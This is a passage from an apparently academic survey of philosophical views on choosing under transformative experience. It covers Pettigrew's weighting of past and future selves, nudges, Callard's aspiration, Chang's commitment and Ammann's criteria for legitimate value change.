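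Pettigrew goes further and calls the reasoning "always deeply mistaken", because it compares the wrong things. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus, each of which starts with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The first pill makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and he is then served the sorbet. The second makes him hate sorbet and hate ice cream only slightly less, and he is then served the ice cream. If he chooses the first menu, he will wish he had the ice cream instead. If he chooses the second, he will be glad he doesn't have the sorbet. But he should plainly choose the first, because he will love what he eats.

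In the adoption case, a parent's gladness reflects the difference between the 9 she would give to adopting and the 3 she would give to not adopting. Pettigrew would compare the parent's 9 with the 7 that the woman would give to a childless life if she stayed childless, and he would also count her present values. This is a good account of which numbers belong in a calculation, but it does not show that gladness is never useful as evidence. Harman can correctly infer that she should work on her paper from the fact that she would be glad she did, without putting that gladness into any calculation.

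Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, faces the opposite problem. She has been planning a novel for five years, and writing it would raise her literary standards. The novel would meet her present standards but not the higher ones, so if she writes it, she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Pettigrew thinks this regret should not affect her decision, for the same reason that gladness should not. Someone who decides by present values can also set the regret aside and write the book if she thinks it worth writing.

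But it matters why Cheragh's standards would rise. If writing would teach her to notice real faults in the book, her later disappointment is evidence that the book is worse than she thinks, and she should lower her opinion of it now. She need not do so if she would merely come to like a different kind of novel.

### How much approval can show

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a person should learn from approval. Suppose that a woman thinks a change is as likely to be good as bad, and then finds out that people who undergo it approve of it afterwards. Her new credence that the change is good should be:

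(credence that it is good × chance of approval if good) ÷ (credence that it is good × chance of approval if good + credence that it is bad × chance of approval if bad)

If 95% of good changes and 95% of bad ones lead to approval, the probability that the change is good is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.475) = 0.5, so she has learned nothing from people's approval, however enthusiastic they are. The same holds for any other percentage, as long as approval follows good and bad changes equally often.

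Now suppose that approval follows 95% of good changes but only 40% of bad ones. Her credence that the change is good should rise from 50% to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.2), or about 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that it is bad. If she had started at only 20%, approval would raise her credence to about 37%, and she should still think the change is probably bad.

On the same figures, disapproval would be much stronger evidence. It follows 5% of good changes and 60% of bad ones, so from even odds, her credence that the change was good would fall to about 8%. People who regret an experience therefore deserve particular attention when the experience tends to make people approve of it.

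These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. To estimate how often people approve of bad changes afterwards, someone must first identify the bad changes without relying on that approval. A parent and a childless person might disagree about which changes are bad, because each would judge by their own values. They could probably agree on some signs of a bad change, such as becoming cruel or losing one's health, but much of their disagreement would remain.

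The calculation also treats approval as evidence of something else, whereas on a desire-satisfaction view of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so being satisfied with parenthood would be part of what made it good for her. Harman contrasts this view with her own. Even if a woman accepts it, predicting that she would be satisfied as a parent does not settle whether to have children, because she might be just as satisfied without them.

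### Nudges and careers

Governments face the same difficulty when they influence what people choose. A *nudge* changes how options are presented without removing any, as when a cafeteria lists healthy food first. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". On one reading, this means that the people nudged would approve of it afterwards if they thought clearly and had full information.

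Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a man who prefers to remain child-free until the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad he adopted. The nudge passes the test of making people better off by their own judgement, although he had not wanted to adopt and the nudge worked by changing what he wanted. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, had already distinguished cases in which a nudge shapes the preferences by which people later judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for transformative choices, since people might be happy whatever they chose. They suggest that measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

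The argument is stronger here than in a private decision, because whoever designs the nudge also influences the values by which people will later judge it. One remedy is to ask for people's approval beforehand as well as afterwards. Pettigrew thinks this fails too, and proposes a test that combines the values people hold at different times.

Sebo and Paul consider an effective altruist, someone who tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good possible, who is choosing a career. She could work in finance and give away much of what she earns, but she might take on bankers' values. She might lose her commitment to effective altruism, or keep it and come to believe that she must spend more on herself to do the most good. She can't be sure whether that belief would be something she had learned or a rationalisation of selfish habits.

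If she decides by her present values, she should treat any loss of commitment as bad. But Sebo and Paul argue that this is in tension with her own ideal of impartiality. They ask why her present preferences should count for more if she expects to be at least as informed and rational in ten years. Giving equal weight to both sets also has a drawback, because she might have to act partly on preferences that reject effective altruism. Sebo and Paul do not choose between the two approaches, but they observe that if she set aside all of her beliefs and values when deciding whose preferences should count, it is unclear how she could evaluate anyone's. She has to begin from her present values, though she may conclude from them that other people's preferences, or her own later ones, should also count.

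### Reasons a person can foresee

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that deciding by present desires makes people absurdly imprudent. In MacIntosh's account of the argument, the desire theory implies that a person may have no reason today to prepare for something he knows he will want later. He may even have a reason to do something today that he will later have a reason to undo. Nagel thought this was irrational and treated the future self as less real than the present one. On his view, reasons are timeless, so someone who foresees a reason must take it into account now.

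Nagel gives the example of a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. He thinks acting on this desire is clearly irrational, although the desire theory seems to allow it. The theory's defenders cannot simply dismiss present desires about the future, because they use such desires to explain why people save money or go to the dentist. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* argues that the theory, correctly understood, can account for both kinds of conduct.

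Parfit made a similar objection, arguing that a person surely has a reason now to avoid agony next year, even if he does not care about it today. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, illustrates the problem with a fearless young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope. The hiker says he does not care at all that, if he falls, he may spend the rest of his life in pain, cursing his younger self.

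*Subjectivists*, who think that all of a person's reasons come from what he cares about, disagree about whether someone has a reason to avoid future agony if he does not now want to avoid it. David Sobel agrees with Parfit that he does, and adds, as a principle of rationality, that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. Sharon Street holds that only present desires count. She argues that because nearly everyone wants to avoid future pain, it is hard to imagine a consistent person who does not, and so people wrongly conclude that such a person must have a reason to avoid it.

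Shemmer thinks Sobel's principle is too demanding. Suppose a man expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract him. The principle would seem to require him to start working towards his future fortune today. Shemmer also thinks Street's view fits badly with experience, since people often believe they should look after their future health even when they would much rather not.

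His own proposal keeps present desires as the source of all reasons. But people often misjudge what they really care about, so they can have good reason to adopt a policy of giving weight to their future reasons. A passing temptation cannot overturn such a policy, even when the person reconsiders, just as an ordinary law cannot override a constitution. The hiker may be wrong that he doesn't care about the rest of his life, and a policy of using a rope would protect him from that mistake.

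These replies do not fully answer the objections to the present-values view. But Nagel's argument is most convincing about needs and wishes that a person will have whatever he does. He will grow old, for example, and need money. A parent's love for her child is different, because the woman will have it only if she becomes a parent. If she stays childless, she does not neglect a future self who wanted that child. So she can accept that the reasons she foresees count now and still deny that she must count reasons her own choice would create. This defence does not help Fernando, whose retired self will want to keep the pension for his children whether or not he opts in today.

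### The charge that the view blocks moral improvement

People sometimes become better in ways that their earlier values may give them no reason to want. Suppose Parfit's young Russian had been not a socialist but a man who despised the peasants and feared that he would soften with age. He could have signed a document that kept the land from them, and made his wife promise never to consent to its release. If present values should decide, his reasons for doing this are as good as the socialist's. Both men regard their convictions as essential to them and would see their later selves as corrupted. Most readers admire the socialist and are appalled by the other man, which suggests that they are responding to the quality of the ideals and not to when each man holds them.

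The view would not have prevented every moral improvement. It applies to changes that people foresee and can accept or refuse, and many improvements were neither planned nor expected. Ben-Menahem's disillusioned communists, for instance, never had to decide in advance whether to change. People may also want to be fair, or to know when they are wrong, more than they want to keep their other values. Their present values would then allow them to welcome a change that they expect to correct them.

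The strength of this reply depends on what the person cares about. A young landowner who wants to treat people as they deserve, and believes he already does, has a reason to listen to the peasants and find out whether his older self would know something he does not. If he only wants to keep them poor, he has no such reason, and the present-values view does not provide one.

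## The view that past, present and future values should be combined

Pettigrew thinks that people owe something to their other selves, which would give the landowner who wants to keep the peasants poor a reason to consider his kinder older self. On his account, a person is a collective of selves who hold different values at different times, and the present self makes decisions on behalf of them all. *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) compares the present self to the head of a university department, where the job of head rotates among the staff. The head may give some extra weight to her own projects, but she must also consider her colleagues' projects.

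His proposal, the *Aggregate Utility Solution*, amounts to partial deference. The chooser gives each of her selves a weight, adds up their weighted utilities for each option and takes the option with the highest sum. She would be deciding by her present values alone if she gave her present self all the weight, and deferring completely if she gave it all to a later self.

To apply the method, she describes each way her life could go as a complete history *s*, including the selves who would live through it and what each of them would value. Then:

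combined utility of *s* = α₁ × U₁(*s*) + α₂ × U₂(*s*) + … + αₙ × Uₙ(*s*)

Here *n* is the number of selves in the history, Uᵢ(*s*) is the utility that the *i*th self gives to the whole history, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The value of an option *a* is:

V(*a*) = sum over the possible histories of [P(*s* if *a*) × combined utility of *s*]

P(*s* if *a*) is her present credence that *s* would come about if she chose *a*. On Pettigrew's view, she averages utilities but not credences, because rational present credences already take account of what she expects to believe later.

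Suppose that Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation, values conservation at 6 today and policing at 3. If she joins the police, her later self will value policing at 7. If she does not, her values will stay as they are, so conservation scores 6 whatever the weights. Leaving her past aside, and writing *w* for the weight of her later self, policing scores:

(1 − *w*) × 3 + *w* × 7 = 3 + 4*w*

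Policing wins only if *w* is greater than 3/4, so Aneri would have to give the officer she might become more than three times as much weight as her present self. In Pettigrew's own illustration, Aneri now values conservation at 5 and policing at 3, and as an officer she would value policing at 10. With those numbers, policing wins if *w* is greater than 2/7. A defender of present values and a defender of deference could both accept the formula and still disagree about what Aneri should do, because they would choose different weights.

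### Why an average

Pettigrew points out that expected utility is already a weighted average of the judgments a person would make if she knew, for instance, whether it would rain, with her credences as the weights.

He also offers a *dominance argument*, which rejects a result because some alternative is better from every point of view. For a single outcome, such an argument could work as follows. If one self values policing at 3 and another at 7, a combined value of 8 is further from both than 7 is. Only numbers from 3 to 7 avoid this problem, and each is a weighted average of 3 and 7. This is a good reason to average if the aim is to stay close to every self, but not a reason to prefer one average to another.

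The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Pettigrew replies that Arrow's theorem does not apply to his own proposal, which uses numbers for how strongly each self values each outcome, not just how it ranks them. His proposal therefore requires those numbers to be comparable between selves.

### How much each self should count

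Even if Aneri gives every self equal weight, her decision depends on how she counts her selves. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021), a self may last for years, from one change of preferences to the next. If Aneri counts this way, she has two selves, *w* is 1/2, and policing scores 5. But she might treat each year of her adult life as a separate self. With five adult years behind her and forty ahead in the police, *w* would be 40/45, or about 0.89. Policing would then score about 6.6, and she should enlist.

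Pettigrew doesn't think rationality fixes the weights. He holds that a person is normally obliged to give each of her selves some weight, and perhaps to give more to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. He also allows her to give less weight to a self whose values seem alien to her, much as people may favour their friends over strangers, or to divide the weights as equally as possible.

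Many philosophers think that past values should not count at all. Parfit thought it would be strange to devote himself to poetry in his late twenties merely because he had wanted to be a poet when he was younger. Pettigrew agrees that some past wishes should not count, but he makes an exception for those of past selves whose sacrifices benefit the present self. For example, a woman with dementia might want to leave her estate to a charity she has just heard about, although she had always intended it for her family. Her earlier selves built up the estate, so she may owe their wishes some weight. She never asked them to save, but people also owe taxes partly because others pay theirs, even if they never asked others to pay. Pettigrew finds it harder to say what a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed owes to his earlier selves.

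Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that this gives people much practical guidance. She discusses the published version of Fernando's case, in which the retired Fernando would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets than give it to charity. The formula allows him to opt in or out, depending on how he weights his values. Pettigrew argues that Fernando can reasonably favour his present self, with whom he shares more memories and values. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. By the same argument, she should choose the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better.

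The formula can accommodate that, as Burri says, but it can accommodate almost any other consideration. She still recommends the book, because she doubts any work in decision theory could do much better. Strohmaier (2021), reviewing it for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests the book treats higher-order values too briefly. Such values might help set the weights, since Fernanda could ask which of her two selves she would rather be, though her answer may change when she retires.

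Pettigrew's account already gives morality one role, since it allows a person to give no weight to a self whose values she takes to be morally abhorrent. Someone who has come to think that eating meat is terribly wrong can ignore the self who enjoyed it. But the young landowner who despises the peasants may find his generous older self abhorrent, and he could ignore him on the same grounds. If the present self decides which values are too abhorrent to count, it regains much of the authority that the weights were supposed to take away.

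Pettigrew himself did not adopt a child in the end. By his own theory, he could rationally have chosen either way.

### Future selves as third parties

Paul insists that people make such choices from their own point of view, which suggests an objection to the analogy with a department. In the analogy, Aneri has to treat the officer she would become as a third party with interests of her own. A head of department who ignores a colleague is unfair to someone else, but it is less clear whom Aneri would wrong by ignoring a version of herself.

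Pettigrew accepts that his view makes prudence look partly like morality. He thinks this fits how people react to someone who saves nothing for old age, whom they often call selfish or callous and not merely unwise. But the officer Aneri might become, unlike that person's older self, will exist only if Aneri makes a particular choice. Pettigrew's formula partly allows for this, because it counts the officer's values only in the history where the officer exists.

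### Nudges and very strong later values

Pettigrew uses combined values to replace Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, which relies on people's approval afterwards. He argues that requiring their approval beforehand as well would not be enough, and illustrates this with a case he calls Unhappy Parent. A childless man values being a parent at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. If he adopts, his values for everything will fall sharply, and he will value being a parent at 12 and being child-free at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, but the government would not help him by nudging him into it.

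On Pettigrew's test, a nudge is legitimate if the person's *combined* values favour it both before and after. Suppose the man gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his later self 1/4. Becoming a parent then scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99. Staying child-free scores 120, which is higher, because his values will not change if he does so. The nudge therefore fails the test.

A second man values staying child-free at 12 and becoming a parent at 8. As a parent, he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, and staying child-free scores 12. Parenthood also scores higher after he adopts, provided he then gives more weight to his new values than to his old ones. Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him.

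This verdict is hard to accept because the man's present preference has so little influence on it. Parenthood is favored whenever the later self's weight exceeds 1/30. If an experience makes people value their new lives enormously, even a small weight for the later self can determine the verdict, whether the experience has taught them something or only excited them. Someone who wanted to pass the test could try to strengthen the later enthusiasm.

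The man has some protection because the nudger must use his weights rather than its own. A government could try to infer them from what he says and from his past choices. If the man has never set any weights, Pettigrew requires strong evidence that he would set them in a way that favoured the nudge. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which Pettigrew compares to putting party propaganda in schools.

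The weights may also change when the man becomes a parent, but Pettigrew denies that he must therefore combine his present and future weights too. Someone choosing for a group must consider what the other members want, but not how they would weigh everyone's wishes if they were in charge.

### Judging a life by the person who leads it

Unhappy Parent resembles a puzzle that Bykvist had described earlier. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, compares two lives that a person might lead. If she led the first, she would be neutral about it and would dislike the second. If she led the second, she would like it, but she would like the first even more. With illustrative numbers:

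| | Her attitude to the first life | Her attitude to the second life |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the first | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads the second | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer the first life whichever she led, so it seems better for her. But she would not like the first life while living it, and she would like the second, so only the second seems good for her. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is. Bykvist concludes that which life is better for her depends on how she would feel about each if she were leading it, not on her preferences between them. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, draws the same conclusion about what a person prudentially ought to do, arguing that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant.

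If Aneri judged each job only by the values she would hold while doing it, she would compare 7 for policing with 6 for conservation and join the police, without needing a weight for her present self. Pettigrew's method also ignores what she would think, as an officer, of the conservation job she turned down. But it counts her present low opinion of policing, because that opinion is part of the history in which she becomes an officer.

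Bykvist's model doesn't settle whether that opinion should count, because he assumes for simplicity that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout any one life. He also gives a reason to take some present attitudes seriously. A person may want to be honest in ten years even if she has stopped caring about honesty. That wish expresses an ideal, and it would not disappear if she learned that her older self would be content as a liar. Someone sets such ideals aside if she considers only how each life will seem to the person leading it.

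### Putting two selves on one scale

The calculation about Aneri assumes that the officer's 7 is on the same scale as Aneri's 6. Decision theorists often measure utilities by asking what risks a person would take. Aneri's worst outcome might count as 0 and her best as 10. If she is then indifferent between conservation for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, conservation is worth 6 to her. But the 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, so the problem Villiger raised about comparing different people's utilities also arises for one person's different selves, as Briggs had pointed out in 2015.

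Both the unit and the zero matter here. When someone chooses for a fixed group, adding 5 to all of one member's utilities makes no difference, because it raises every option equally. But the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so adding 5 to her utilities raises only policing's score. Her 7 would become 12, and policing would score 3 + 9*w* and win once *w* exceeded 1/3.

Comparison would be easier if all of a person's selves wanted the same thing underneath. Someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. Pettigrew can't find anything that plays this part when a person adopts a child, so he considers other solutions:

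- The economist John Harsanyi suggested that someone can imagine being each of two people and judge whose situation she would prefer. Aneri might do the same with two of her selves. But Paul denies that a childless person can imagine life as a parent, so this may fail in the very cases where Pettigrew needs it.
- Another rule gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and everyone's best outcome 1. On this rule, a man who dreams up ever more horrible tortures raises the utility of his lemon ice cream, although he likes it no more than before.
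- The philosopher Jacob Ross, writing about uncertainty between moral theories, proposed using outcomes on which the theories agree as fixed points. Aneri might similarly assume that both of her selves value chocolate ice cream equally. But the officer who eats it is also an officer, which she now values more, so the whole outcome has changed in value even if her taste in ice cream hasn't.

Pettigrew's own solution, *matching intervals*, compares differences in value. The officer might judge that the value she places on policing has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between policing and conservation. That gap was 3, so policing is now worth 3 + 3 = 6 to her on the old scale. A similar judgment about another outcome would fix the rest of the scale. This avoids asking her how intense her desires are in absolute terms, but she has to remember accurately how much she used to care. She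 can also make the judgment only after her values have changed, so Aneri would have to estimate it in advance, perhaps by asking officers who remember their own earlier values.

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that the standard method of measuring utilities by gambles goes wrong when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. A mountaineer who could climb without danger would have a different experience and lose much of the sense of achievement. People may also enjoy winning a nearly worthless prize because winning was so unlikely. The standard method cannot measure such values accurately because it assumes that a chance matters only for the good it might bring. Randell thinks many transformative choices are like this. For example, a new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and may later be proud of having faced that risk and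 still helped her students.

Pettigrew had already conceded that people's willingness to take risks does not always match the strength of their desires. He treats gambles as a measure of desire that is occasionally inaccurate, whereas Randell argues that it is systematically inaccurate for certain experiences. This is convincing for mountaineering, which many people would value less if it were safe. It is less convincing for teaching, since Randell herself accepts that the job would be objectively better without the risk of becoming uncaring. A defender of the method might also describe the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb", so that its utility includes the value of having faced the danger.

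### Later selves that nobody can list

Pettigrew's formula requires a detailed list of histories, including what every self in them would value. If each of Aneri's selves gave one number to policing as a whole, that number would depend partly on the self's beliefs about what the work involves, so combining the numbers would mix those beliefs in with the selves' values. Pettigrew discusses Matthias Hild's objection that averaging can then rank the options differently depending on how finely someone describes them. Pettigrew replies that Aneri must describe each history in enough detail to include everything that any of her past, present or possible future selves cares about. She cannot do this if a future self might care about something she has no concept of yet.

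She could add an entry for selves she cannot describe, as a chooser can do for unforeseen outcomes. Suppose that *w* is 0.8, so that policing scores 6.2 and beats conservation. Now suppose Aneri thinks there is a 20% chance that police work would instead turn her into someone she cannot foresee, who would value policing at *x*. If she gives that self the same weight, policing scores:

0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × *x*) = 5.08 + 0.16*x*

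Policing then beats conservation only if *x* exceeds 5.75. Aneri has to estimate *x* on her present scale, but she cannot use matching intervals for a self whose concerns she cannot describe. She also doesn't know whether that self deserves a weight of 0.8. If she would find its values abhorrent, she may give it no weight, and policing falls to 5.56.

The number of later selves may be unknown too. Pettigrew makes the weights add up to 1 in every history, but he admits this may be implausible when some histories contain more selves than others. An extra period of life with new values could lower a history's average even if the person was glad to live through it. Average utilitarianism, the view that the best population is the one with the highest average well-being, faces the same difficulty, because adding happy people can lower the average.

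Aneri could limit the effect of her ignorance by giving all later selves less weight. If *w* were 0.25, policing would beat conservation only if the unforeseen self valued policing above 47, on a scale where 10 is the best outcome Aneri can now think of. But she would then be deciding almost entirely by her present values.

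## The view that the process of change should be judged

Aneri can find out a good deal about how the police would change her, even though she cannot describe her future self well enough to weigh its values. She can ask whether instructors tell recruits the truth, and whether recruits can leave after the first month. If such facts are reason enough to trust a change, she could accept it without knowing what she would value afterwards. Parents who send a daughter to university are in a similar position. They usually cannot say what she will care about when she leaves, and many hope she will come to care about something new.

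### Learning to care about music

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, describes Bill, who has never liked classical music but begins to open himself up to it. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect music to relieve his stress or make him seem sophisticated, and the effort takes time and money away from things he already cares about. If someone asks why he bothers, he can mention the value of music, but his answer will sound hollow because he does not yet appreciate that value.

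Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration*. An aspirant works to acquire a new value for its own sake while only partly grasping it. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls the aspirant's reason for acting a *proleptic reason*. Someone with such a reason knows that her appreciation of something is defective and feels the need to improve it.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) says that a proleptic reason has two sides. The nearer side appeals to the person as she is now, and only the person she becomes can fully see the farther side. Bill might go to a concert because he admires his teacher's taste and senses that there is more in the music than he can hear. If admiration were his whole reason, he could stop once he had pleased the teacher, just as a student who only wants a good grade can stop once she knows enough to pass.

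Callard contrasts aspiration with *self-cultivation*, in which a person changes herself to serve a value she already has. While visiting relatives in Hungary, Callard decided she was being a bad guest by refusing their meat dishes. She gave up vegetarianism and tried to enjoy the food, because she already valued hospitality and could see exactly what she would gain. When she began a doctorate in classics, by contrast, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She came to see the value of the work as she did it, translating thousands of pages and learning Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin.

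An argument adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson seems to leave no room for aspiration. If Bill's new values follow from his old ones, he has only worked out what he was already committed to. If they don't, the change came from luck or other people rather than from him. Callard replies that this argument assumes the earlier self must supply the standards. On her view, Bill's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the listener he is trying to become, although that listener does not exist yet. She uses Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea. They can never step off the boat, but by working on it from aboard they could still turn a rowboat into a warship, or even an airplane.

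*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that the learners in Callard's *Aspiration* are strangely joyless. It argues that Callard replaces a partial grasp of one reason with two reasons, an ordinary one that the learner has and an aspirational one that she lacks. Such a learner would respect music without wanting to listen to it. This is a fair criticism of the two-reason description, but the idea of aspiration can be kept without it. Callard also writes that people partly appreciate many of the values they do not fully appreciate, and someone who enjoys one movement of a symphony has an ordinary reason to hear the rest.

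### Parenthood as a longer effort

Paul's prospective parent seems to face a sudden break between everything she knows and parenthood. Callard thinks that people rarely become parents this way. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, that they imagine and fantasise about parenthood, and watch other people's children while considering what having their own would be like. The process can stall and start again. A couple may at some point say "let's go for it", but that decision is only one moment in a longer transformation.

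Other large changes come about gradually. The encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* observes that smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, does not transform anyone. But after decades together, a couple may have a bond that they could not have imagined beforehand and that has changed what they want from life.

This describes many planned families well. It is less helpful to the woman in Paul's talk who has no wish for children, because she has no inkling of what parents value and so has nothing to aspire to. Callard reports that people who are fiercely attached to their independence can become wonderful parents, but also that some people never manage to see things differently and live with a sense of loss. Paul could add that watching other people's children teaches someone little about having her own. But Callard's view requires only that it teach her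 enough to take the next step, not enough to foresee the result.

Callard's theory also doesn't explain how to tell a good value from a bad one. She shows how a person might reasonably work towards a value they cannot yet see, but in her essay on education she states that she is simply assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. A recruit to a cult may likewise have an inkling of something profound, look up to his mentors and work very hard.

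Callard's account of mentors offers one way to distinguish the two. A patient can leave her cure entirely to a doctor because she already knows she wants to be well, but an aspirant has to grasp a value herself, since grasping it is her whole aim. Callard compares the aspirant to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who leans on a helper less and less as she finds her balance. She therefore thinks teachers should not treat university students as children, whose parents know what is good for them, or as customers, who know what they came to buy. If a recruit depends on his mentors more every year, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody can yet say whether his new values are good.

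### Committing to an option

Chang also asks whether a person makes a change herself or merely undergoes it, but she looks at the moment of choice. Some choices transform people only through later events. For example, Mike May had been blind for 43 years and had broken several downhill skiing records when an operation partly restored his sight in 1999. He went from being a highly capable blind man to a partially sighted one who had trouble identifying Coke cans in a shop.

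A person can also change herself by committing to an option. According to Chang, she has the power to do this when her options are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Suppose that having a child would be neither better nor worse for a woman than staying childless. If the two were exactly equal, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child the better choice. If having a child still wouldn't be better with the nanny, the options are on a par.

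The woman can then commit herself to some feature of one option, such as the bond between parent and child. Chang thinks this commitment gives the woman a new reason to have a child and changes who she is before any child arrives. The reasons she already had still come first. If having a child would make her suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice. This restriction prevents people from justifying whatever they like just by choosing it.

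Someone who has a child because all her friends are having them is drifting, in Chang's sense. Someone who chooses an option for no reason is "plumping" for it. Parenthood may transform either of them, but they have not transformed themselves.

Commitment gives a person something she can endorse in advance. She can endorse the parental bond, for example, without knowing what else she will come to value. But commitment gives her no control over what happens next. A recruit who commits himself to his comrades may still come home cruel. Chang also allows that people make commitments without noticing, so a person may find it hard to tell whether she is committing or drifting. Chang's example is a man who thinks of himself as a carefree bachelor but would die to protect the partner he has lived with for decades.

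### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

Anyone who justifies a change in values by how it came about has to say which processes are acceptable. In *Premise one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ammann (2023) begins by arguing that human values really do change, and distinguishes three kinds of change. In *replacement*, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when Anna comes to think that animals matter morally and stops eating meat. In *development*, a person adds a value and keeps the others, as when Bob comes to value compassion but still values courage. In *refinement*, an existing value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also means not deceiving people in other ways.

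Ammann holds that a genuine value change must show in how the person reasons and acts, and that it must have been able to go another way. Clara, for example, might instead have come to care about whether people are honest gladly or only from duty. If she could have developed in only one direction, she would just have been developing a value she already had. Obeying a gunman does not count as a value change either, because the person's values stay the same.

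A sceptic could reply that only shallow values change. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when she learns that it is empty, but she likes chocolate as much as before. New information alone explains her loss of interest. Similarly, when Garry comes to love poetry, perhaps he has only found a new source of the pleasure he always wanted. Ammann objects that anyone can explain away any change by supposing a deeper value that stayed fixed. Knowing that Garry wants pleasure isn't enough to predict whether he will take up poetry or jazz. This shows that the supposed fixed value predicts very little, but it could still exist.

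Ammann's main argument is that people meet situations for which their values have not prepared them. Modern contraception, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women, and people had to form new attitudes to answer them. Nobody is born with a view about everything that might happen, so she thinks that some of these new attitudes must be genuine changes.

She then argues that whether a change is *legitimate* depends on how it comes about. She proposes two criteria: how far the person directs the change themselves, and how far they remain able to slow, stop or redirect it.

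Three of Ammann's characters end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies one jazz video after another. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's is harder to classify, because the algorithm serves a company's commercial interests and may encourage compulsive viewing, but it does not coerce anyone. Since all three now value the same music, the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they came to value it.

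Ammann presents these criteria as a starting point, and *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies the distinction to AI systems, which should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The criteria work well for medication. An antidepressant may change what a person cares about without giving her any reasons, but she can decide to take it and later decide to stop.

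Ammann's test works less well for parenthood, which nobody can stop halfway. A planned pregnancy is about as self-directed as a large change can be, but after the birth the parent has lost much of her power to turn back. She can still resist some of the effects, such as by protecting time for her friends. Ammann accepts that her test will sometimes exclude good changes, but she thinks giving up legitimacy would risk much worse. The test would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow still opt out.

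### Whose standards define a good process

Elsa and Daniel may both say afterwards that they have discovered how good jazz is. If the values they end up with decide whether the process was a good one, both processes count as good. Callard deliberately gives authority to the later self and describes the earlier self as borrowing it. Years later, an aspirant can say that music was what she was seeking all along. But a person might become any of several different people, each of whom could say the same about something else.

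Callard makes an exception for a smoker who thinks carefully and resolves to quit. The smoker is in a better position to judge then than she will be when she craves a cigarette, so her resolution should stand. Callard denies that an earlier self has this advantage when someone is acquiring a new basic value. That may be true of Daniel, but Elsa was surely in a better position to judge before the cult drugged her.

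Judging the process by the old self's standards creates a different problem. A landowner who despises the peasants might regard any conversation with them as manipulation and his friends' flattery as honest advice. He could then reject every process that might soften his attitude toward them, so judging the process would protect his present values just as effectively as using those values to judge the outcome.

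A standard that both selves accept would avoid this. In the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Marcus Arvan summarises his proposal to act on principles that a person's present self and all her possible future selves can rationally endorse together. He argues that only moral principles of fairness qualify. Such principles would presumably rule out deceiving a recruit. But Elsa may come to think that deceiving newcomers is fine if it helps them to love jazz. Arvan could answer that this view isn't rational, but the dispute would then be about what makes a view rational.

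People often agree more about a process of change than about the values it produces. A mother and her childless friend may never agree about which of them has the better life, but they can agree that nobody lied to the mother or kept her from talking to people who regretted having children. A test for this kind of deception or interference can exclude some changes without assuming that either woman is right about parenthood.

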